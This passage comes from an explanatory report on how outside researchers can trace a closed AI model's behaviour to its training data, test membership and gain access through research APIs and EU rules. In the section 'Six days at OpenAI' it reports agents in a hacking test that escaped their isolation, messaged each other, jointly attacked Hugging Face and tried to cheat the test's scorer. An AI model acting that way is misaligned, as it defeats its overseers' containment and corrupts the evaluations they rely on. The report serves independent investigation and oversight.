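A researcher who has the training data but not the model can train another model on the same data, compute influence scores on this proxy, and use them as estimates for the original. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* sorts the possible situations by what the researcher has:

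| Available to the researcher | Choice of proxy |
|---|---|
| The model's general type and its outputs | Same type, optionally trained to copy the outputs |
| General type only | Same type |
| Outputs only | A guess, optionally trained to copy the outputs |
| Neither | A guess |
| The full design, but too little computing power to train | An untrained model, or the public model that the original started from |

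The researchers computed TRAK scores on each proxy. They then retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of its data to calculate each proxy's linear datamodeling score (LDS), where 1 is a perfect ranking. ResNet-9 is a small network that classifies images as cats or dogs.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS after copying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 100% | 0.324 | 0.332 |
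| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 100% | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 3% | 0.104 | 0.100 |

For a proxy model, having a design closely related to the target's mattered more than size. Making the proxy copy the target's outputs hardly helped, because two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients. ResNet-18 did badly as a proxy even though the target was also a ResNet, so knowing only that a commercial model is a transformer, as nearly all language models are, may not be enough to choose a good proxy. The language experiments can't settle this because every proxy in them was a version of GPT-2.

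The scores are also low for the identical designs, so a good proxy preserves most of an already weak estimate. In another test, a copy of GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the dataset scored 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 of a copy that had. TRAK may therefore have mainly measured how the texts relate to one another for any GPT-2 model, and only slightly what a particular copy had learned from them.

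Proxies look more reliable for predicting the effect of changing a whole dataset. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. Models with 57 million weights used 175 times less computation than models with 760 million, but changing the dataset generally affected both in similar ways. On some tests, this held even when the small models did no better than guessing. A proxy too small to write a coherent argument about rent might therefore still show, through its log-probabilities, which way a category of articles shifts a larger model's output. The smallest proxies were less reliable on two question-answering tests, and even 760 million weights is tiny by current standards.

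All of this work assumes that the researcher has the full training set. Researchers don't have it for most commercial models, and this is a bigger problem than not knowing the model's design. For example, a researcher could train a proxy model on public web pages and find that tenants' forums make it favour rent caps. But the company may have filtered those forums out of its own training data, in which case the result would explain the proxy and not the company's assistant.

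### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A researcher without the training set can still test whether the model trained on a particular text. This is called membership inference. Training on a text makes the model more likely to produce it, so the simplest test statistic is the text's average log-probability per token.

The difficulty is that some texts are easier to predict than others. A plainly written article can get a higher log-probability than an unusual one, even if the model trained only on the unusual one. Stronger tests therefore subtract the log-probability from a reference model that did not train on the text:

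$$T(x)=\frac{1}{n}\bigl[\log p_{\text{target}}(x)-\log p_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. If $T(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the researcher concludes that the target model was trained on $x$.

The false-positive rate of a test for training data is the chance that it wrongly flags a text the model never trained on. This rate matters because such texts can greatly outnumber those the model did train on. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 articles were in the training data, and that a test detects 3.8% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would correctly flag about 8 articles and wrongly flag 998. An AUROC can hide this problem because it averages the test's performance over all possible thresholds.

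The 3.8% comes from the most carefully controlled test so far. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the same data in the same order, except for a few thousand inserted documents. They had paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. Ai2's own model was the reference because it differed only in not having seen those documents.

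In the main comparison of 4,832 pairs, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more likely on average than those of its partner. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, but varied too much between documents to identify many individually. The test had an AUROC of 0.767 and detected 3.8% of the trained-on documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score detected 8.8%. No test without a reference model detected more than 1.6%.

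Detection was much easier for some documents than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Repetition also made detection easier. With a separate threshold for each number of exposures, the test found 6% of papers the model had seen once, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. The last two figures are rough because only one or two documents determined each threshold. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

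Other large tests also show limited success on pretraining data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, some with the text in question and some without. But the AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models that had seen each text once, and was 0.553 for the largest, which had about 1 billion weights.

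*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best method averaged 0.68. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text.

Fine-tuning data are easier to detect than pretraining data because there are fewer of them. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports detecting 12.4% of the fine-tuning texts of Llama 3.1 8B at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection gets harder as the fine-tuning dataset grows. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the AUROC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.724 with 250,000.

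Evidence adds up across documents, so it is easier to test whether a model trained on a collection than on a single document. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. They needed 14 when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before the 50 billion tokens. An outsider studying a closed model is unlikely to have a reference as good as any of these.

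### Why a control group is needed

Much of the early success of membership tests came from poor comparisons. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as non-training texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple classifier identified 94.7% of the training texts, with a false-positive rate of 5%, by telling older articles from newer ones without consulting the language model.

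Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the random order of the training data. They took a checkpoint from partway through a run and compared texts the model had already seen with texts it would see later. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none of six published methods told the two groups apart with an AUROC significantly above chance.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better benchmarks would not solve the problem. Calculating the false-positive rate for an article requires knowing how the model would respond to the article if it had been trained without it, and outsiders can't retrain the model to find out. Comparing the article with other texts is a poor substitute, because they may differ from it in ways unrelated to training.

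Even a seemingly perfect control can fail. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because publication led to reviews and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter, and the model would have trained on those.

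Banaei and colleagues found that training on related text can raise a text's likelihood more than training on the text itself. Inserting some arXiv papers into the training data made other arXiv papers, which they had not inserted, about 4.3% more likely per token. Training on a particular paper made it only about 2.3% more likely beyond that. When they compared 13 of the uninserted papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

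How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A publisher suing for copyright infringement has to show that the company used the publisher's own articles, not just similar ones. Someone trying to explain a slant in a model's answers about rent might care more about whether the model was trained on that kind of article at all. But even if it was, the slant could still come from preference tuning.

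These tests are also difficult to run on closed models because they need the log-probability of a text that the researcher supplies, which OpenAI's API doesn't return.

### Planting markers in advance

A data owner can create a sound control group by adding something random to a text before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a meaningless string, called a canary, hidden in the code of a news page, where a web crawler would collect it but readers would not see it.

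The owner draws the canary at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible strings and keeps the others unpublished. Later, the owner ranks all the strings by how likely the model finds them. A model that has never seen the canary has no reason to prefer it, so the chance that it ranks among the top $k$ is

$$\text{false-positive rate}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of strings. With 1,000 possible strings, the real one would reach the top ten by luck at most 1% of the time. This holds whatever else is in the training data, provided that the canary doesn't affect what other people publish. The rule would fail for Harry Potter's name but should hold for a string that nobody reads.

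Another kind of marker is a watermark. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the owner of a dataset has a language model rephrase it, using a secret key to make certain words slightly more common. A model fine-tuned on the rephrased data tends to use those words more often too, which the owner can detect by checking its answers against the key. The check needs only the model's text, so it would work where log-probabilities are unavailable. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a method with a guaranteed limit on false positives and demonstrates it on four models, also at the fine-tuning stage. Pretraining is harder because the marked text would be a far smaller share of the data.

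Canary strings don't work well for reinforcement learning, which changes a model's behavior more than its memory of particular texts. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) therefore planted a behavior instead of a string. They wanted to detect whether a company that trains a model on customers' feedback also uses the documents those customers upload, which it may have promised not to do.

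The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and asks the model to answer in an odd style whenever the marker appears, for example with a particular sequence of emoji. The auditor then rates answers in that style highly. If the company trains on the conversations with the documents included, the model should learn to associate the marker with the style. The auditor later measures whether adding the marker to new documents makes the odd style more likely.

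Chen and colleagues simulated this for two tasks. For each task, they trained 100 small models, half with the documents and half without, and used canaries for 1% of the training examples.

| Task | AUROC | Violations detected at a 10% false-positive rate | 5–95% interval for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 0.756 | 67% | 33% to 77% |
| Summarising meetings | 0.762 | 60% | 43% to 71% |

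A conventional canary string had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. In the question-answering task, the marker made the odd style only about 8% more likely, and the language models learned about a fifth of the preference that the reward models had. The effect disappeared when canaries made up less than 0.1% of the examples.

An outsider would have a harder time than these figures suggest. A determined auditor could produce about 310 conversations, which is one per cent of the 31,000 examples that Chen and colleagues give as the size of InstructGPT's dataset. But the company might filter many of them out, and a dataset built from a popular product's conversations could be much larger. The test also needs log-probabilities or, in their place, a great many repeated answers. Finally, the researchers set the detection threshold using 50 models that they knew had not been trained on the documents,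 and nobody outside the company has such models.

Markers also have to be in place before training. They can't explain a slant an assistant already has, because nobody marked the articles or conversations that might have caused it. A housing charity that started marking its reports today could learn whether next year's model trains on them, but not whether they affected the model's answers on rent.

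### Reconstructing which models shaped the data

One model's habits can pass to another through training data, as the sycophancy in Olmo 3 did, so it helps to know which models wrote or selected that data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) tries to reconstruct this from public documents. Its system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read technical reports, dataset descriptions and training code. It records every model or dataset that contributed, then repeats the search for each one.

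For four well-documented releases, including Olmo 3, ModSleuth found 1,060 relationships that a second AI model confirmed from the cited sources. The best result from a general-purpose assistant given the same task was 314. No complete list of these relationships exists, so the share that ModSleuth missed is unknown.

Some of the connections involved several steps. The developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, trained it on web pages about mathematics selected by a classifier that had learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's own description does not mention Llama 3's role. In a larger count of 1,654 relationships, 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, and only 28 involved building one model directly from another's weights. A researcher who looked only at which model a developer had started from would miss most of the possible routes of influence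 between models.

For the rent question, such a map identifies models that may have influenced the answer. ModSleuth found that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judged some of the answers in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and wrote answers for its preference data. If Olmo 3's answers favoured rent caps, a researcher could ask Qwen3-32B the same question. A similar slant would make the connection worth testing, but both models could have picked it up separately from the web. The map doesn't measure how strongly one model influenced another, so it can't show that Qwen's judgments produced a particular answer. Showing that would require retraining Olmo 3 with a different judge.

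The method can find only what developers disclose, and Adhikesaven and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. Much of their evidence came from the kind of code that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. A closed model with few known dependencies may therefore have others that its developer hasn't disclosed.

Statistical tests can sometimes reveal a connection that a developer has not disclosed. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model descends from another. Models memorize recent training text better than older text, so the test measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the original model's training texts and checks whether the later ones score higher. Because the original developer shuffled the texts, an unrelated model's scores should not depend on their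 order, which gives the test a sound control that ordinary membership tests lack.

They tested it on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a pattern in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. The test requires the original model's training texts in the order they were used, and the likelihood of those texts under the suspect model, which a researcher may have to estimate from repeated answers. If a commercial assistant turned out to descend from OLMo, the researcher could search OLMo's training data for articles on rent caps and check whether OLMo already had the slant. Judges and filters are much harder to uncover this way because they leave little or no trace in the finished model's weights, as Adhikesaven and colleagues point out.

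## Providing deeper analysis through a research API

Outsiders wouldn't need proxy models or membership tests if the provider ran the analysis on its real model and training data. The researcher would send a request, and the provider's servers would run the calculation and return only scores, short passages or summary figures. NDIF already runs researchers' experiments this way, but on models whose weights are public. A company with a closed model must also decide how much the results may reveal, and researchers need a way to check whether the results are genuine.

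### One influence request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether opinion pieces in favour of rent caps pushed the assistant toward its verdict. No leading provider is known to offer such a service, but a request could work like this:

1. The researcher applies with a description of the question and the method. The provider opens an account that covers only this project, has a fixed computing budget and closes on a set date.
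2. The researcher submits the prompt, one answer for rent caps and one against, the dated version of the model, and the attribution method with its settings. The request also names the groups of documents to compare, such as opinion pieces on each side and a random sample.
3. Software logs the request and checks that it fits the approved project and budget. It also checks whether the account's requests, taken together, would reveal something that the provider would refuse to release in one piece. A member of staff looks at anything unusual.
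4. The provider's servers calculate the gradient of the log-odds between the two answers and compare it with the stored fingerprints of the documents. The weights, gradients and documents stay on these servers.
5. The software adds up the scores in each group, rounds the totals, withholds results for very small groups and removes personal details from any passages it returns.
6. The researcher receives the results with a signed receipt that identifies the model, the document index, the code and the settings.

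In step 5, rounding the scores before adding them up can change the total. If 100,000 forum posts each have a score of 0.001, rounding each score to two decimal places first gives a total of zero, while adding them up first gives 100.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend several of these controls for outside evaluators in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute. The recommended controls include endpoints limited to a defined task, session logs, reviews of query patterns and accounts that expire automatically. The report also lists differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any single document.

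The noise has to be about as large as the effect of replacing one document. If the software caps every score at 0.1 in either direction, replacing one document in a group of $n$ changes the group's average by at most

$$\frac{0.2}{n}$$

For 10,000 documents the noise is 0.00002, which would hardly affect an average score of 0.001. For ten documents it is 0.02, or 20 times the score. Researchers could therefore study large categories of text but not single articles. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because scores for single documents are often unreliable anyway. But the cap would understate the scores of the rare documents that score very high. The provider would also have to limit the number of requests, because each one reveals a little more.

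### Attribution endpoints, enclaves and proofs

Seekr's attribution service is a simple working version. A customer submits a question and the ID of a fine-tuned model, and can include an answer the model has already given. The service returns question-and-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data, each with its source file and an influence level of high, medium or low. Unlike the provider of a closed model, Seekr doesn't have to hide this data from customers, because they supplied it.

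The service leaves out preference and reinforcement tuning, and it searches only the data from the round of fine-tuning that produced the model. If the customer built the model in several rounds, an empty result may mean that the influential example was in an earlier round. Three levels are also too coarse to add up across a category or to compare with the result of retraining.

A secure enclave could let a provider load its weights and a researcher load private questions without either seeing the other's material. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change, and it can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, which would be awkward for an analysis that takes days. The provider and researcher must also trust the chip's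 maker.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation on secret inputs gave a stated result. The provider could use one to prove that an influence score was calculated from its weights and documents without revealing either. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves and proofs will probably have to become more efficient on large calculations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

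This is a serious obstacle because attribution jobs are so large. For the model and corpus that Chang and colleagues used, calculating all the gradients would take 100 processors a little over two days. If proving the work took 1,000 times as much computation (an invented figure), the same processors would need about six years. The provider could instead prove only the final comparison between the answer and the stored fingerprints, but that would not show that the fingerprints were correct.

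### Six days at OpenAI

On-site access needs no new technology, because researchers go to the provider's offices and work with material that they can't take away. The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach worked this way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms of their access. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

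The incident began during a test of hacking skills, in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question and chose the period to examine. The investigators planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

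They received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. They saw far more of the models' reasoning than any customer does. However, they could not query the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either.

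The investigators could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack but could not test them, because they had no access to the model. With access, they could have removed another agent's message and resampled to see how often the agent still joined.

The agreement also excluded investigating how the behaviour had arisen in training. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have explained why they followed one another's requests. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

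The transcripts were too long to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but could not rule this out. They also found that it often uncritically accepted the agents' view of their own actions.

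OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published report, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this worry affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

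Goyal and colleagues say that OpenAI was not required to report the incident, because California's SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Investigators who depend on a company's invitation have little power to insist on broader terms.

### Checking the provider's work

A provider that runs the analysis itself could make a mistake, such as using an outdated index, or deliberately alter the results. The researcher therefore needs evidence that the service used the deployed model, ran the stated calculation and searched all the training data.

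To identify the model, the provider can publish a hash of its weights, a short code that in practice changes if any weight changes. Each request's receipt would include this hash, and an enclave could confirm that the software had loaded matching weights. This doesn't show that the public chatbot uses those weights, unless its answers come from an enclave too. The researcher can compare answers from the research API and the public chatbot using the statistical tests that detect unannounced API changes. Both must have the same system prompt and filters, or the tests may detect differences in those instead.

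The arithmetic is easier to check. For methods such as EK-FAC, an influence score for the log-odds between answers A and B must equal the difference between their separate scores:

$$I(z,\ A\text{ versus }B)=I(z,A)-I(z,B)$$

A researcher can request all three on different days and see whether they agree, allowing for rounding and added noise. This check would catch a provider that made up its numbers carelessly, but not one that set the score of every embarrassing document to zero, because zero minus zero is zero. It also doesn't work for TrackStar, which rescales the gradients.

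A researcher can use planted examples to test the whole attribution calculation. The researcher gives the provider 1,000 documents, 20 of which teach an invented fact, and asks it to fine-tune a copy of the model on all of them. The provider doesn't know which 20 teach the fact, at least until someone reads the documents. If the attribution service ranks those 20 no higher than the rest, either the method doesn't work or the provider didn't run it properly. Trying the same test on an open model first would help the researcher tell which.

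An independent auditor could go further by recalculating some of the scores on the provider's machines. The provider would first have to commit to its results, for example by publishing a hash of them, so that it couldn't correct them after learning which ones the auditor had picked. If it had altered 5% of the scores, a random check of 60 would find at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx0.95$$

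But if it had altered only 20 scores out of a million, the same check would find an altered score about 0.1% of the time. So the auditor should also check the documents with the highest scores and any that the researcher names.

It is hardest to show that the index is complete. A hash can prove that the provider hasn't changed the index since a certain date, but not that the index was complete to begin with. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts they worked with. They picked 100 random messages that agents had sent and looked for the transcripts of the agents that sent them. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that the dataset covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

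Researchers could test an index in much the same way by searching it for passages that the model can recite word for word. A missing passage would be a reason to ask for an explanation, although the model might have learned it from a slightly different copy. This test provides little evidence about text the model can't recite, which is most of its training data. For stronger evidence, an auditor could restart training from one checkpoint with the listed documents and check whether this produces the next checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues repeated part of OLMo 2's pretraining, but a provider would have to give the auditor its training code and a lot of computing power.

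Checks that use only returned results will probably remain weak against a provider that tries to deceive researchers. In Goyal and colleagues' manipulation test, auditors who saw only the predictions of a small classifier could not detect substituted responses, no matter how many queries they made. A research API would therefore need at least one independent body with deeper access than the researchers who use the API.

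### Providers' objections and the replies

Companies worry most about losing trade secrets and about competitors copying their models. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access increases these risks. For example, log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another.

Hurel and colleagues rated these risks after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that the harm would be much harder to cause without it. "Rebuilding" means learning enough about how the developer made a model to produce a similar one.

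| Access | Copying the model | Rebuilding it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and log-probabilities | Medium | Low | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and Google supported the project. The ratings also apply to broad types of access. A service that returned only the average influence of 10,000 documents would reveal much less than the documents themselves. The "high" ratings for training data are therefore a stronger argument against handing over the data than against offering a research API.

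Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can let evaluators use some white-box tools through an API without giving them the weights. They also recommend temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, staff screening and supervised reading rooms. Hurel and colleagues add environments from which nobody can export data, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Other industries already use these measures for sensitive work, but there is little experience of using them for white-box research on a leading closed model.

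Training data also contains personal information and copyrighted text. Keeping the documents on the provider's servers and removing names from passages would reduce the privacy risk. Copyright is harder to deal with, because confirming that a book was in the training data could help its publisher sue, even if the search shows none of the text. Returning only each document's type of source would reduce this risk, but then researchers couldn't check whether the documents were relevant.

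Outside access also takes up staff time. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI during what they call an unusually busy period. Charnock and colleagues suggest following shared standards to reduce time spent negotiating, and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. An API could save more time by applying the same checks to every request, but the company would have to build it first, and staff would still have to review unusual requests.

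Charnock and colleagues think the benefits of wider access may outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But most of those assessments involved only black-box access, so they are weak evidence that the same is true of deeper access. A company may gain public trust from a short outside test but see little to gain from letting researchers trace its model's faults to its training data.

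### What EU rules require

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Hurel and colleagues report that, where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards of "appropriate" access: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The code doesn't explain what these involve. The commitment concerns serious risks from the most capable models, so a researcher studying a model's slant on rent caps probably couldn't rely on it.

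The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms and search engines, may be more useful. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties this brings, so as of early December 2026 it doesn't yet have to give researchers data under these rules.

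Once the duties apply, Article 40 of the law will let vetted researchers request non-public data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain it. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must also concern a "systemic risk" in the EU or a company's measures against one. These risks include harm to public debate and elections, so a study of political slant could qualify.

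Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the company is established then has 80 working days, which it can extend, to send the company a formal request or explain why it won't. Someone who applied in the first week of January 2027 might wait until late April for OpenAI to receive the request. OpenAI could then ask for changes or for mediation.

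Commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. One option is a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The company or a third party can run it, and the company can't restrict the researchers' choice of software unless the coordinator's conditions allow this. This is close to a research API, except that a regulator decides what the researchers may see. The law firm Slaughter and May also expects safeguards for proportionality, confidentiality and trade secrets.

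It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never use search, but they argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine.

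The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's guidance doesn't mention training data, model internals or filter logs. Filter logs seem the easiest to request, because companies should list data about their measures against systemic risks in a public catalogue, and a filter could be such a measure. Researchers can also request data not in the catalogue.

The case for access to training data is less direct. Vermeulen and Lemoine believe OpenAI's risk assessment should consider the model's whole design, "from training data to output ranking". Researchers can request data that helps them understand the same risks, but this doesn't necessarily entitle them to search the training data. Nothing in the guidance suggests a right to weights or activations.

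Another problem is that influence scores don't exist until someone calculates them. A company can ask a coordinator to change a request on the grounds that the data doesn't exist, and it's unclear from the guidance whether a researcher can require the company to run a new analysis. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks to news sites. Google could presumably answer much of that from records it already keeps, but OpenAI would have to run a large computation to estimate which documents made ChatGPT favour rent caps.
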